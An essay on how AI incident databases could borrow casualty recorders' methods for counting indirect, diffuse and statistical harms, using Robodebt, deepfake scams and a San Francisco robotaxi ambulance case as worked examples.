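# Counting indirect and reverberating harms in AI incident tracking

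## AI incident databases and casualty recording

An AI incident database is a public collection of cases in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. A typical entry might concern a driverless taxi that hit a cyclist, or a man whom police arrested because facial recognition software misidentified him. Casualty recording is the older practice of documenting each death in a war or other violent crisis individually, with its date, place and cause and, where it can be found, the victim's name.

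AI incident databases and casualty recording both suit harm that happens as a distinct event. When a missile hits a market or a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, a recorder can say who was harmed and when. But much harm is delayed or spread across many people. Shelling cuts the power to a clinic, and patients die weeks later of illnesses the clinic would have treated. Pricing software adds a few cents to every tank of petrol in a state. Casualty recorders were struggling with indirect deaths like those of the clinic's patients before AI incident databases existed, and they have documented how they handle them, including what they leave out. Their rules are an obvious place to look for methods that could be used to count AI harms.

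### The AI trackers

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020, at first under the name of the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil-society groups. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which exists to advance the database, now runs it. Anyone may submit a report, which is a source document, usually a news article. Editors then attach each report to the incident it describes, so ten articles about one crash count as one incident. According to *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026), the database held more than 5,000 reports. In early November 2026, the highest incident number on its home page was 1814. The true total is a little lower because editors retire a number when two records turn out to describe the same event.

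*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. The harm is "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on every claim. They classify a hazard or recurring concern with no qualifying event separately, as an AI issue.

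The list's growth depends a good deal on where the editors look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 148 new incidents for May to July 2026 but warned readers not to treat clusters among them as rates. Kosovo, for example, accounts for a surprisingly large share of these incidents because manipulated videos around its election caught Atherton's attention and led to a deliberate search of past local press coverage. Kosovo may therefore have no more AI-generated political fakery than its neighbours.

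The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which draws on news articles from Event Registry, a news-aggregation service. Software groups articles about the same event, labels the event an incident if harm has happened or a hazard if harm could plausibly follow, and generates a short justification for the label. In November 2026 the monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, some ten times the AI Incident Database's figure. The difference does not mean that the monitor recorded ten times the harm, because its total includes hazards as well as incidents. One day's hazards, for example, included Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed American ban on Chinese data-centre components.

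Charlie Pownall started the AIAAIC Repository ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") in 2019. As the word "Controversies" suggests, it includes public disputes about a technology as well as events that hurt someone. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a large language model to sort 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by type of risk, cause and severity, so adding its figure to the database's would count the same incidents twice.

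The tracker's classifications are useful but less reliable than they look in the charts. In a pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity of harm was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' eventual consensus at least that well, but 0.31 is a low standard. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also cautions that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that users should treat any trends as indicative.

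The developers of these trackers took their models from industrial safety. The AI Incident Database's founders had aviation and computer security in mind, and the MIT team points to aviation, healthcare and nuclear power. No published work appears to apply casualty recorders' standards to AI incidents, although casualty recorders and AI trackers both piece together most of their cases from what witnesses, journalists, courts and officials have made available. In aviation, by contrast, an airline must report a crash to an authority with powers to investigate it.

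### Casualty recording

Dardagan and Sloboda, writing for the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2016, trace modern casualty recording to the 1990s and the wars in the former Yugoslavia. They say that no later project has matched the scope of *The Kosovo Memory Book*. Iraq Body Count, which the two co-founded, applied the same approach to Iraq and maintains the largest public database of violent civilian deaths there since the 2003 invasion.

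For years, casualty recording had no shared idea of good practice. Dardagan and Sloboda complained that the difference between the best and worst practice went unnoticed because nobody had defined it. The same complaint would apply to AI incident tracking today. Their organisation, Every Casualty Worldwide (now Every Casualty Counts), hosted a working group of more than 20 representatives from recording organisations and from the bodies that use their data. The group drew up the 58 *Standards for Casualty Recording*, which cover matters from definitions and method to the safety of witnesses. The Standards describe casualty recording as a systematic process to record every individual killed in armed violence. This excludes people who were injured or harmed indirectly. Dardagan and Sloboda call immediate, violent deaths the starting concern, though not necessarily the final one.

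The United Nations mission in Afghanistan set up a casualty recording system in 2007, and others followed in Iraq, Libya, Somalia, the State of Palestine, Ukraine and Yemen. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote up this experience in its *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019), which it describes as the first UN publication on the method. Recorders who follow the guidance must investigate every allegation within their chosen scope, including obscure ones. For each case, they try to establish when and where it happened, the type of incident, how many people died, what killed them, whether they were civilians and who was allegedly responsible. Independent sources must corroborate the account. An entry in the record does not in itself mean that anyone broke the law.

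Casualty recording is slow work, and OHCHR advises organisations to weigh it against other uses of their time. It is useful when the warring parties take the figures seriously. In Afghanistan, UN staff used their casualty data in talks with the parties, including the Taliban, and the talks led to changes in "no-strike lists", which list places that forces must not attack.

A total built this way is a *documented count*, in which each unit is a particular death that somebody checked. With a statistical estimate, surveyors might conclude from a few thousand households that 20,000 people died in a province, but they could not list all 20,000. OHCHR accepts both kinds of figure but wants them kept separate, with the method stated for any number that does not rest on individual cases.

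### Why recorders mostly keep to direct deaths

OHCHR defines a direct death as one that recorders have reasonable grounds to believe resulted directly from the conduct of hostilities, whether through a weapon or another method of war such as deliberate starvation. An indirect death results from a loss of access, worsened by the conflict, to essential goods and services such as food or health care. The same distinction applies outside war, where direct harm comes from an act or a system itself and indirect harm comes through something that the first event damaged or disrupted. Writers on conflict also use *reverberating effects* to mean the consequences that spread from the original damage over time and place.

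In armed conflict, OHCHR has generally recorded only deaths and injuries from weapons, an even narrower scope than its definition of a direct death. The UN mission in Libya, for example, said in its January 2019 casualty report that its figures excluded executions after capture and casualties "caused as an indirect consequence of hostilities".

OHCHR's reason for this is practical, because information on indirect deaths is likely to be "emblematic rather than systematic", or to depend on estimates and samples. It does not argue that a death from untreated diabetes matters less than a death from a shell. A recorder may learn of one woman who died because fighting had closed the road to the pharmacy. Her case shows that such deaths occur, but not how many, and the recorder cannot find the rest by following up allegations because most such deaths never produce one. Counting them takes a survey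 or a model, which gives an estimate rather than a record of individual cases.

OHCHR allows an exception for recorders whose scope is narrow enough in time, place or type of injury. They may be able to document indirect or non-weapon cases individually and still cover them all. Its example is deaths from starvation tactics in a single besieged town. The obstacle therefore depends partly on how much a recorder tries to cover, and someone tracking AI harms could narrow the scope in the same way, for example by following one system in one hospital for a year.

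Counting only direct deaths leaves out many indirect ones, though how many is hard to determine. A briefing paper from the Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, cites an older estimate of roughly four indirect deaths for each direct one in recent conflicts. It also notes that researchers have no agreed way to decide which method best captures the full toll.

### The UN's three layers

Leaving most of the dead out of the figures was a problem for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which include a target to reduce violent deaths everywhere by 2030. Indicator 16.1.2 measures progress in wars by the number of conflict-related deaths per year for every 100,000 people in the places at war. OHCHR's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) defines those deaths to include indirect ones. Recorders cannot produce that total from case files alone, so OHCHR's *Technical Guidance Note on SDG Indicator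 16.1.2* sets out a "concentric approach" with three layers.

The innermost layer is the documented count of direct deaths. The next layer is an estimate of undocumented direct deaths, which statisticians derive from surveys or from the documented cases if those data are good enough. The outermost layer is indirect deaths, for which OHCHR uses epidemiology and *excess mortality*, meaning all deaths that would not have occurred in peacetime, whatever their causes. The peacetime level of deaths is the *baseline*.

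The third layer does not simply stack on top of the other two. Excess mortality covers direct and indirect deaths together, so an analyst who wants the indirect ones has to subtract:

indirect deaths ≈ (all deaths − baseline deaths) − direct deaths

The direct deaths in that calculation are the first two layers combined. If the second layer's estimate is too low, the deaths it misses from shootings and bombings are counted as indirect deaths. Any error in the baseline also carries over in full to the indirect figure.

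Casualty recording in Syria illustrates the first two layers. OHCHR at one stage stopped producing casualty figures for the country because reliable information was so hard to get. The UN Human Rights Council then asked it to resume, and *Strengthening national data collection for 16.1.2* (Steffan, 2022) presented the results for March 2011 to March 2021. OHCHR combined eight sources, including Syrian monitoring groups, government records and its own files, and then estimated how many civilian deaths all eight had missed. Documented and estimated deaths together came to 1.5% of Syria's population at the start of the war.

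The estimate changed the trend as well as the total. On documented cases alone, civilian deaths mostly fell after 2012. When estimated undocumented deaths are included, the worst year moves to 2013, with a possible further spike in 2014 and 2015. Steffan's team could break down the documented deaths by weapon and alleged perpetrator, but the estimated ones only by year, sex, age and province. Anyone who wants to hold a particular army to account, or to get a particular tactic changed, still needs the documented cases.

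The worldwide figures still cover only direct deaths. UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives 37,163 documented direct civilian deaths for 2025, down 23% from at least 48,011 the year before. Recorders could not establish whether another 13,165 of the dead were civilians. OHCHR's 2024 metadata states that "further work will be needed" to cover indirect deaths, and Every Casualty's *SDG indicator 16.1.2 and OHCHR Guidance on Casualty Recording* likewise names them as the part of the method most in need of development. The UN therefore has no finished procedure for indirect harm that could be applied to AI, but it does have a clear category for such harm and keeps it separate from other harm.

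### Diffuse, delayed and systemic harm

Direct and indirect harms differ in how they reach people. Some AI harms are hard to record for other reasons, even when they are direct.

*Diffuse harm* is harm spread thinly over many people. Incident 1559 in the AI Incident Database covers allegations that petrol stations in California used Kalibrate's fuel-pricing software to coordinate higher prices. If the allegations are true, every driver who filled up at those stations paid the cost directly, but hardly any would have noticed, let alone complained. The case reached the database only because someone publicly accused a named company.

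*Systemic harm* falls on an institution, a market or a shared resource. The AI Incident Database's *Why "AI Incidents"?* gives the example of a trading algorithm that sets off a "flash crash", a sudden collapse in prices during which billions of dollars change hands. Some traders lose money in a crash and others gain it, but the damage to the market's reliability can't be assigned to any particular person. Atherton and McGregor allow for this kind of harm, since the harmed party in a record may be a "social system", but casualty recorders count only people, so they could not record it.

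*Delayed harm* appears long after its cause. On 10 November 2026 the OECD's monitor listed a warning from Andrea Nahles, the head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, that AI may eliminate about 800,000 jobs in the country over 15 years, though Nahles also expected new jobs elsewhere. The software labelled the warning a hazard because no harm had yet occurred. The same day, it gave the label "incident" to news that the airline Qantas would cut 850 corporate jobs in a move to outsourcing and AI. If the German losses happen, they are unlikely to be announced all at once. They would result from thousands of separate decisions over many years, such as leaving a post unfilled or closing a branch, and AI would be one of several reasons for most of these decisions.

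## What one record counts

A bomb that kills 40 people in a market is one incident, while 40 separate shootings that kill one person each are 40 incidents. Comparing them by number of incidents makes the shootings look 40 times worse, even though the death toll is the same. To prevent this, casualty recorders count incidents and people separately. The AI Incident Database's editors record incidents but keep no running count of the people harmed. This omission matters far more for a system that sends demands for money to several hundred thousand people than for a car crash.

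### Incidents and people in casualty records

Giger's *Casualty recording in armed conflict* compares records of incidents with records of individuals. Incident records usually give the weapon and the parties involved, and recorders can produce them while the fighting continues. They are good for finding patterns, such as high civilian casualties when armies use explosive weapons in towns. Records of individuals are better for holding someone to account, but they take longer, and the fullest usually appear after a war has ended, sometimes decades later.

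Iraq Body Count records both incidents and individual victims. For each incident, its researchers extract 12 items, including the date, place, weapon, and minimum and maximum number of deaths. If newspapers disagree about whether a car bomb killed 30 or 35 people, the researchers can enter both figures under the same incident. For each victim, they look for a name, age, gender, marital status, parental status and occupation. Much of this personal information is often missing, but according to Every Casualty's *Iraq Body Count*, every entry has at least the number killed, the place and the time. Every Casualty's *What data should casualty recorders collect?* also treats the number killed as the minimum a recorder can accept when the victims' names, ages and sexes are unknown.

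A case generally needs OHCHR's minimum data before it enters the count, and these also include the number of people killed or injured. Names are not compulsory, but OHCHR expects recorders to make every effort to find them. It recommends including verified deaths even when the person has not been identified. Leaving these deaths out can distort the record as well as lower the total, for example where most of the unidentified dead are women and children.

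In Syria, OHCHR applied a much stricter rule. It counted a killing only if it had the date, the place, and the victim's first name, family name and father's name. The father's name separated people who shared the other two. A rule like this helps when several organisations are documenting the same war, because recorders can more easily recognise one death on two lists and avoid merging two deaths into one. But it also excludes a victim whose neighbours knew only his first name.

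For its later study of the war's first ten years, OHCHR again counted only records with a full name, an established date and a known governorate (province). UNOG Newsroom's *UN Human Rights Briefing Shamdasani on Syria casualty figures* reports 143,350 individually documented civilian deaths. Statisticians estimated another 163,537, for a total of 306,887, so the documented figure leaves out more than half of the estimated toll. The naming rule does not explain the whole gap, since some deaths never reached any list.

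Strict rules about what counts as an event also lower totals. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a research project on organised violence, counts an event only if it caused at least one direct death at a specific place on a specific date. EUAA's *Sources civilian casualties*, from the European Union's asylum agency, warns that this contributes to "seemingly low estimates". A credible report that a dozen villagers died "somewhere in the province last month" may not qualify because it lacks a specific place and date.

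### How the AI Incident Database divides up events

The AI Incident Database's editors call each numbered record an incident ID. In the October 2026 version of their guide, Atherton and McGregor define it as covering a specific event or a "traceable episode". It can therefore stand for one collision or a government programme that ran for years. Consequences such as a lawsuit, a recall or an apology normally go under the same number.

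Two other classes date from 2022, when the editors had a backlog of submissions that did not describe incidents. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of researchers who showed that small changes to street signs could fool image-recognition software. Nobody had yet used the trick on a real road, so there was no incident. The editors created the "AI issue" class for such cases.

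The editors also had nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints used by Palestinians, which were harder to place. They were waiting for a known case of misidentification before creating an incident. McGregor and colleagues acknowledged that the system's existence could itself be treated as a violation of privacy. But Palestinians might say that a checkpoint staffed only by soldiers would harm them too, and then it is unclear how much of the harm to attribute to the AI.

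If every misidentification at those checkpoints then became known, creating a full record for each would overwhelm the editors. McGregor and colleagues therefore proposed the *variant*, a further event involving the same system, with similar causes and harms. A thousand misidentifications could then be recorded under a single incident. Each variant takes its number from the original incident, so AIID:900.14 would be variant 14 of incident 900.

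Atherton and McGregor now apply the term "variant" narrowly. They advise editors to link two events as related incidents, not variants, if the system involved in one of them is unknown. Editors may also create a new incident when recording an event as a variant would hide a different place, actor or institutional response.

When the same people use the same tools for the same purpose, as in an organised disinformation operation, editors may treat the whole campaign as one incident. They may also give part of it, a *constituent event*, its own incident ID if it has something worth looking up separately, such as a date, victim or consequence. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create separate IDs merely to add a record for every post, image or target.

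These rules are reasonable ways to organise an archive, but they make the number of incidents a poor measure of harm. If one gang used cloned voices to defraud ten pensioners, editors could create one incident for the gang's campaign, ten for the separate frauds, or eleven for both, although the number of victims would be ten in every case.

The obvious remedy is to record the number of victims, but none of the fields Atherton and McGregor tell editors to complete is meant for it. The field for harmed parties takes names and classes, such as "elderly scam victims", and one label can stand for three people or three million. Editors usually have to put any number in the written description, where a researcher can't easily add it to figures from other incidents. Two fields for the minimum and maximum number of people harmed, like Iraq Body Count's, would fit the existing records. Editors would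 often have to leave them blank, but users would then know how many incidents had no figure.

### Five questions about one news report

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of this system because it harmed so many people through one repeated calculation. The government welfare agency, Centrelink, was looking for people who had claimed too much in benefits. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the scheme divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, by 26 to estimate their income for each fortnight. It then compared the estimate with what the person had declared. If people did not answer a request for more information, Centrelink assumed they had declared the wrong amount, and it raised a debt against them, according to Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* (2023).

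The estimate is correct only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. A student might live on benefits with no earnings for the first half of the tax year, then find a job and earn A$26,000 in the second half. The calculation spreads her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. She then appears to have hidden A$13,000 while she was on benefits, though she declared everything correctly.

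Atherton and McGregor's five-question test for an incident can be applied to The Sydney Morning Herald's *20,000 people sent Centrelink 'robo-debt' notices found to owe less or nothing* (2017), an early news report in which the government admitted the errors.

1. Is there a specific event? Yes. One agency sent the notices under one scheme, so they form a traceable series.
2. Can one identify an AI system? The report concerns an automated debt system. Whether that counts as AI is a matter of dispute.
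3. Did the system help to cause the harm? Yes, because averaging could create debts that people did not owe, and the notices would probably not have gone out in the same way without it.
4. Did anyone suffer harm, or nearly suffer it? Yes. People received demands for money that they did not owe, or did not owe in full.
5. Is the evidence adequate? Yes. The figures come from documents that the responsible minister presented to Parliament.

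The article therefore passes if Robodebt was an AI system. Editors filed it under the AI Incident Database's existing *Incident 57*, which covers the whole scheme and has 39 reports, rather than creating a new incident.

Even these early figures mix two units, people and debts. The Sydney Morning Herald wrote of 20,000 welfare recipients. A Guardian article in the same file reported that Centrelink had reduced 7,456 debts to zero and another 12,524 in part, a total of 19,980. The numbers are close, but one person can have several debts, so it isn't safe to substitute one count for the other.

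### Robodebt and ten deepfake scams

The final figures were far larger. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022) reports the Federal Court's finding that the government had unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people. It had recovered A$751 million from 381,000 of them. *Accountability and justice*, a report calling for a royal commission, gives nearly identical numbers and adds that private debt collectors often pursued the debts.

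Other counts of the victims are higher. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. A headline in the database's file reports the government refunding 470,000 debts. Some of the differences probably arise because the sources count different things. A person who received a notice did not necessarily have an unlawful debt, and not everyone with a debt paid it. A careful record would specify which of these it counts.

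In the AI Incident Database, Robodebt is one incident, dated 1 July 2015. The record's title refers to "Thousands" of people and its description to "hundreds of thousands". Under the guide, an ongoing harm is normally dated from its start, so a chart of incidents by year would put the whole scheme in 2015, although it continued until 2020.

By comparison, ten unconnected criminals might each use a deepfake (a realistic AI-generated imitation of a real person) to steal A$50,000 from a different victim. Editors would ordinarily create ten incidents, because the victims, dates and criminals all differ. They also could not easily treat the scams as variants, since they would seldom know which software each criminal had used.

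| What one counts | Robodebt | Ten deepfake scams |
|---|---:|---:|
| Incident IDs | 1 | 10 |
| People with an unlawful debt, or defrauded | 433,000 | 10 |
| Money taken | A$751 million | A$500,000 |

The scams make up 91% of the 11 incidents but only about 0.002% of the people affected. About 15,000 such scams would involve as much money as the government wrongly recovered. A newspaper that used the database to report that "deepfake scams now far outnumber failures of automated welfare systems" would describe the records correctly but badly mislead readers about the harm.

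Counting people gives the same weight to someone who repaid A$200 and someone who lost a house deposit, a difference that severity scales try to capture. It is also slow. In 2017 the public knew of about 20,000 faulty Robodebt notices, but the court did not approve the settlement for victims until June 2021. Editors should not have to wait years for a final number of victims. They can create an incident after the first reliable news report and revise the number as evidence comes in, as casualty recorders do.

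Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to use scale "as a substitute for harm". An hour-long chatbot outage is not an incident just because it annoys 10,000 users. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to include. But when everyone agrees that there was harm, as with Robodebt, scale should matter, and a count of incidents still doesn't reflect it.

#### Was Robodebt AI?

Monash Lens states that Robodebt was not an AI system. One of the annotators who classified Incident 57 agreed, using the definition of AI from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The annotator judged that the system was probably pure automation or a set of rules with no machine learning. But software that applied an MIT taxonomy to the same incident recorded "AI" as the main cause. The file also has clearer errors. For example, an entry under an older CSET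 scheme says "No" for whether the public sector used the system, although a government department ran it.

Atherton and McGregor define AI broadly, as machine capabilities that people commonly associate with human intelligence, such as prediction and classification. An AI system may include rules, databases and human staff, but such capabilities must play a meaningful role in it. Robodebt's calculation, which divided by 26 and compared two numbers, is a weak example of such a capability. The better argument for including Robodebt is that it took over a judgement that officials used to make. As the University of Queensland notes, earlier uses of algorithms to find overpayments still involved human oversight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme avoided the question of whether the scheme used AI by discussing "automated decision making" and "data matching", both of which were certainly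 part of it.

Whether to include Robodebt depends on what the database is for. Engineers will learn little from it about how machine-learning systems fail, but it is an excellent case for anyone studying what happens when a government lets software accuse people of owing money. Whether the software had learned from data made no difference to the people who received the letters.

Whether to include simple automation matters much more for a count of people harmed than for a count of incidents. Excluding Robodebt would remove only one of roughly 1,800 incidents in the database, but it would remove 433,000 people from a count of those harmed, possibly a large share of the total. Anyone publishing a count of people should therefore give it both with and without simple automation.

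### When the only evidence is a statistic

Robodebt was vast, but each debt could be traced to a letter and a named person, whereas some harms are visible only in statistics. If a source presents an aggregate risk or a statistical disparity without identifiable events, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file it as an issue "until the underlying incidents can be resolved".

Under the rule, an incident can still involve harm to a whole group, provided that its members faced a consequential decision in a particular setting. If a named company's hiring software rejects 30% of the women who apply and 25% of equally qualified men, editors could record the women who applied there as the harmed party. If researchers find the same gap in anonymous data from hundreds of employers, their study is an issue rather than an incident because it identifies no employer or particular decision, even though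 it may cover far more rejected women.

One reason for the rule is that others can check an incident with a named company and a date, and the company can contest it. A statistical gap between the men and the women is harder to test, since the two groups may differ in ways the researchers did not measure. The rule also prevents double counting. If one of the rejected women sues and editors record her case, a second entry for the study would count her rejection again, and nobody could remove the overlap because the study contains no names.

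The underlying incidents may never be identified. Suppose the study covers 10,000 women. The software rejected 3,000 of them, and would have rejected 2,500 at the men's rate. If the groups are equally qualified, about 500 women lost a chance of a job because of the software. But any one of the 3,000 might have failed anyway, and neither she nor the employer can tell whether she is one of the 500. More reporting will not help, because the evidence for the harm exists only at the level of the group, so an editor who waits for individual cases may never be able to record it.

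The rule also puts two very different kinds of harm in the same class, the AI issue, defined as an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". The doctored street signs fit the first half of that definition, since nobody had crashed. The 500 rejections have occurred, so they fit only the second half, and they fit it poorly because researchers have detected the harm but cannot identify the people affected. A separate class for harms with statistical evidence and no identifiable victims would keep them out of the incident count without grouping them with laboratory demonstrations. Editors could attach the study's estimate to each of these harms and leave the estimate out of any total of documented cases.

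In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) listed harms to society and harms spread over thousands of people among the hardest for editors to handle. The database had just over 750 incidents at the time. One was Incident 348, in which YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the election. Paeth and colleagues could not establish that any individual viewer had suffered harm, but the editors had chosen to include such cases as incidents.

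Under the 2026 rule, editors might well classify a new submission like Incident 348 as an issue. The guide's rules are defaults that editors can depart from, and it does not require them to reclassify old records, so the database may contain incidents that they would classify differently today. OHCHR cautions casualty recorders against changing their definitions too often, because earlier data may become unusable. Anyone who plots AI harms to society over several years should check that an apparent decline is not just the result of a change in classification.

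Paeth and colleagues had trouble setting the boundaries of an incident even when the victims were identifiable. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. The editors could not tell exactly when the faulty part of the system came into use, or when the harm to a separated family could be considered over. They also saw a case for treating each family as its own incident. Linked records would remove the need to choose, because the scandal could be one incident with an entry for each known family beneath it.

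### Harms with no natural unit

Some harms would be hard to count even with perfect information about every person involved. *Accountability and justice* found that Robodebt had made many people less willing to trust government services. That harm is in addition to the A$751 million, and refunding the money does not necessarily repair it. Someone who received no letter might also have seen the news and decided not to apply for a benefit they were entitled to.

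AI-generated fakes raise the same problem for trust in information. Atherton and McGregor provide a label, "Epistemic integrity", for incidents that seriously impair the ability of some audience, institution or process to know or check what is true. The label helps researchers find such incidents but doesn't measure how much trust was lost, and ten labelled incidents may do no more damage than one. Damage under another of the guide's labels, "Environmental quality", is easier to measure, since researchers can count polluted water in litres and emissions in tonnes.

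Deaths are easier to count than losses of trust because a person dies only once, on a particular day. Arguments about who died, who was responsible and whether to count indirect deaths can be fierce, but casualty recorders have never had to decide what counts as one death. If two lists contain the same name, father's name and date, a recorder can usually remove the duplicate. Trust can fall a little and recover. The same person may lose some of it to a fake video in March, a dishonest politician in April and a newspaper's mistake in May, and could not say how much of the loss each one caused.

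One could count a proxy instead, such as fake videos or the people who watched them. Both have clear units, but a video that two million people laughed at may do less damage than one that 300 election officials believed. Surveys can measure trust more directly. If a survey in a country of 20 million adults found that the share who trust videos of public figures had dropped from 60% to 55%, that would mean a million fewer people trusted them. It would still be wrong to record a million victims, because some of those people have merely learned that videos are easy to fake and are now harder to fool.

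## Linking a harm to an AI system

Anyone tracking AI harms needs to establish a link between the harm and an AI system, because a system can appear in the same news story as a death without having had anything to do with it. Casualty recorders face a similar problem in wars. If a shopkeeper is shot in a city where two armies are fighting, they have to decide whether he was a casualty of the war or the victim of a robbery before counting him. They call the link between a death and the conflict the *nexus*.

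### How casualty recorders establish a nexus

OHCHR names five kinds of evidence for a nexus: the place, the time, the victim's background, the identity of the alleged perpetrator and the cause of death or injury. Recorders usually need several of them. The shopkeeper's death near the front line is weak evidence on its own, since robbers also operate there. If a shell killed him, that is almost enough to establish the nexus. If he was shot, his background might help, for example if gunmen had spent that week killing other members of his religious minority. Once recorders have chosen their criteria, they should collect the same information for every case so that they apply the criteria consistently.

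Place and time are less useful for linking a harm to an AI system. A fake video may reach its victim from a server on another continent, months after someone made it. The link therefore depends mostly on what caused the harm and which system was involved. Atherton and McGregor give an example of a false link, in which a company gathers employees' data for an AI programme and then exposes the data through ordinary, badly managed access controls. Because AI played no part in the leak, the event falls outside the AI Incident Database.

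Recorders often know which side killed someone without knowing which group did. If a mortar shell comes from a district where several allied militias operate, a recorder can attribute the death to a broad grouping such as "anti-government elements". Later talks with the warring parties may help identify who was responsible. Similarly, if nobody knows who built the tool behind a scam, the AI Incident Database's editors can enter "generative AI developers" as the developer and "scammers" as the people who used it. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to name OpenAI or Google just because a company's products are popular or the output looks familiar.

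A broad grouping does little to help someone hold one militia or company to account. But leaving the case out would be worse, because it would bias the record towards harms that are easy to trace to whoever is responsible.

OHCHR doesn't treat an entry in the record as proof that anyone broke the law, partly because recorders often cannot tell. If a shell aimed at an ammunition store kills the family next door, whether the attack was lawful depends partly on whether the harm to civilians was disproportionate, and a recorder may be unable to judge that without knowing what the commander knew. The recorder counts the family either way, because they died in the war. OHCHR says high numbers of such deaths may still point to violations. In crises short of war, it expects recorders to generally determine whether a violation took place, partly to keep ordinary murders out of the record.

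Atherton and McGregor take the wartime position. Editors can call an AI system "implicated" in a harm without claiming that its developer acted unlawfully or that anyone has proved a technical defect. For example, a hospital might follow every rule when it buys and uses diagnostic software that still misses a tumour. Editors can record that harm without waiting for a court to rule on negligence.

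### Is a blocked ambulance direct or indirect harm?

After linking a death to a conflict, a recorder decides whether to classify it as direct or indirect. Recorders don't all draw this line in the same place.

OHCHR's metadata for the UN indicator on conflict deaths lists denial of access to essential goods and services, such as an ambulance being stopped at a checkpoint, as a cause of direct deaths. But Every Casualty's *Direct and indirect conflict deaths* gives an example of an indirect death in which someone with a life-threatening illness could not reach a hospital because of hostilities.

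These two examples differ because soldiers at a checkpoint stop a particular ambulance, whereas fighting can close a road without anyone deciding to keep a patient from hospital. OHCHR, like Every Casualty, would probably call the death on the closed road indirect, but their definitions seem to give different answers for the checkpoint. Every Casualty reserves "direct" for deaths that result from violent actions, and refusing to raise a barrier is not obviously violent. Every Casualty also classes a death from a road accident with a military vehicle as indirect, while OHCHR's list of causes for direct deaths includes "accidents related to conflict". Two careful recorders using different definitions could therefore report different numbers of direct deaths from the same files.

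Suppose a driverless taxi stops across the end of a narrow street and traps an ambulance behind it for six minutes. The patient, who is bleeding internally, dies. The death is indirect under Every Casualty's definition, because nobody attacked the patient, who died from a lack of timely treatment. OHCHR's checkpoint example suggests the death is direct, because an identifiable obstacle stopped a particular ambulance.

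However, OHCHR also requires that the acts, decisions or purposes behind a direct death were "in furtherance of or under the guise of armed conflict". The soldiers may have had such a purpose, but the taxi stopped because its software could not interpret the flashing lights. If AI trackers kept an equivalent condition about purpose, hardly any accident could count as direct harm, even one in which a driverless taxi ran someone over. Dropping the condition would make the ambulance patient's death direct.

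For AI incidents, it is simpler to ignore purpose and ask whether the victim was harmed through the loss of a service or resource. The patient lost six minutes of medical care, so the death is indirect. It would have been direct if the taxi had hit the patient. Some researchers will prefer OHCHR's reading, and they can still use the record if it gives the whole sequence (the taxi stopped, the ambulance waited six minutes, the patient died) as well as the label. Every Casualty notes that some recorders keep indirect deaths separately. Doing the same would let AI trackers include such a death without adding it to the direct ones.

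### A real ambulance in San Francisco

In a letter dated 8 July 2026, the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, raised the problem of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* (NHTSA, 2026), describes a "clear pattern" over several months, including cars that blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters.

The best-known case is older and shows how hard it can be to link such an obstruction to a death. On 14 August 2023, a city bus in San Francisco hit a man who had fallen to the ground behind it. The New York Times' *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023) cites a fire department report that two taxis run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise had stopped in two lanes of a four-lane street. The ambulance could not leave until someone moved a police vehicle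 that stood in another lane. The man died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching hospital.

In its report, the fire department partly blamed the taxis: "This delay, no matter how minimal, contributed to a poor patient outcome" (quoted in Gizmodo's *A Robotaxi Was Blamed for a San Francisco Man's Death*). Cruise replied that its car had never impeded the ambulance. Cruise's footage appeared to show one taxi leaving before the crew loaded the patient, and the ambulance driving past the other about 90 seconds after loading him. Weeks later, the fire chief and the city's transport agency said in a joint statement that the chief "has not attributed this pedestrian death to Cruise AVs".

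The event is now Incident 563 in the AI Incident Database. According to the editors' note, city officials stated that the delay did not contribute to the death. That claim is stronger than the words Gizmodo quotes. A fire chief might decline to attribute a death to a delay because the delay made no difference, or because nobody can tell whether it did.

*Cruise Robotaxis Block Ambulance, Contributing to Pedestrian Death in San Francisco* (2023), an entry in the OECD's monitor, includes an AI-generated explanation that the taxis' malfunction "directly led to" the man's death. The entry also has an explanation for each news article, and a few of these describe the taxis' contribution as indirect. The monitor includes both direct and indirect harms, so the wording didn't affect whether this event was included. But a researcher who used these explanations to count direct deaths could get a different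 answer depending on which article they opened.

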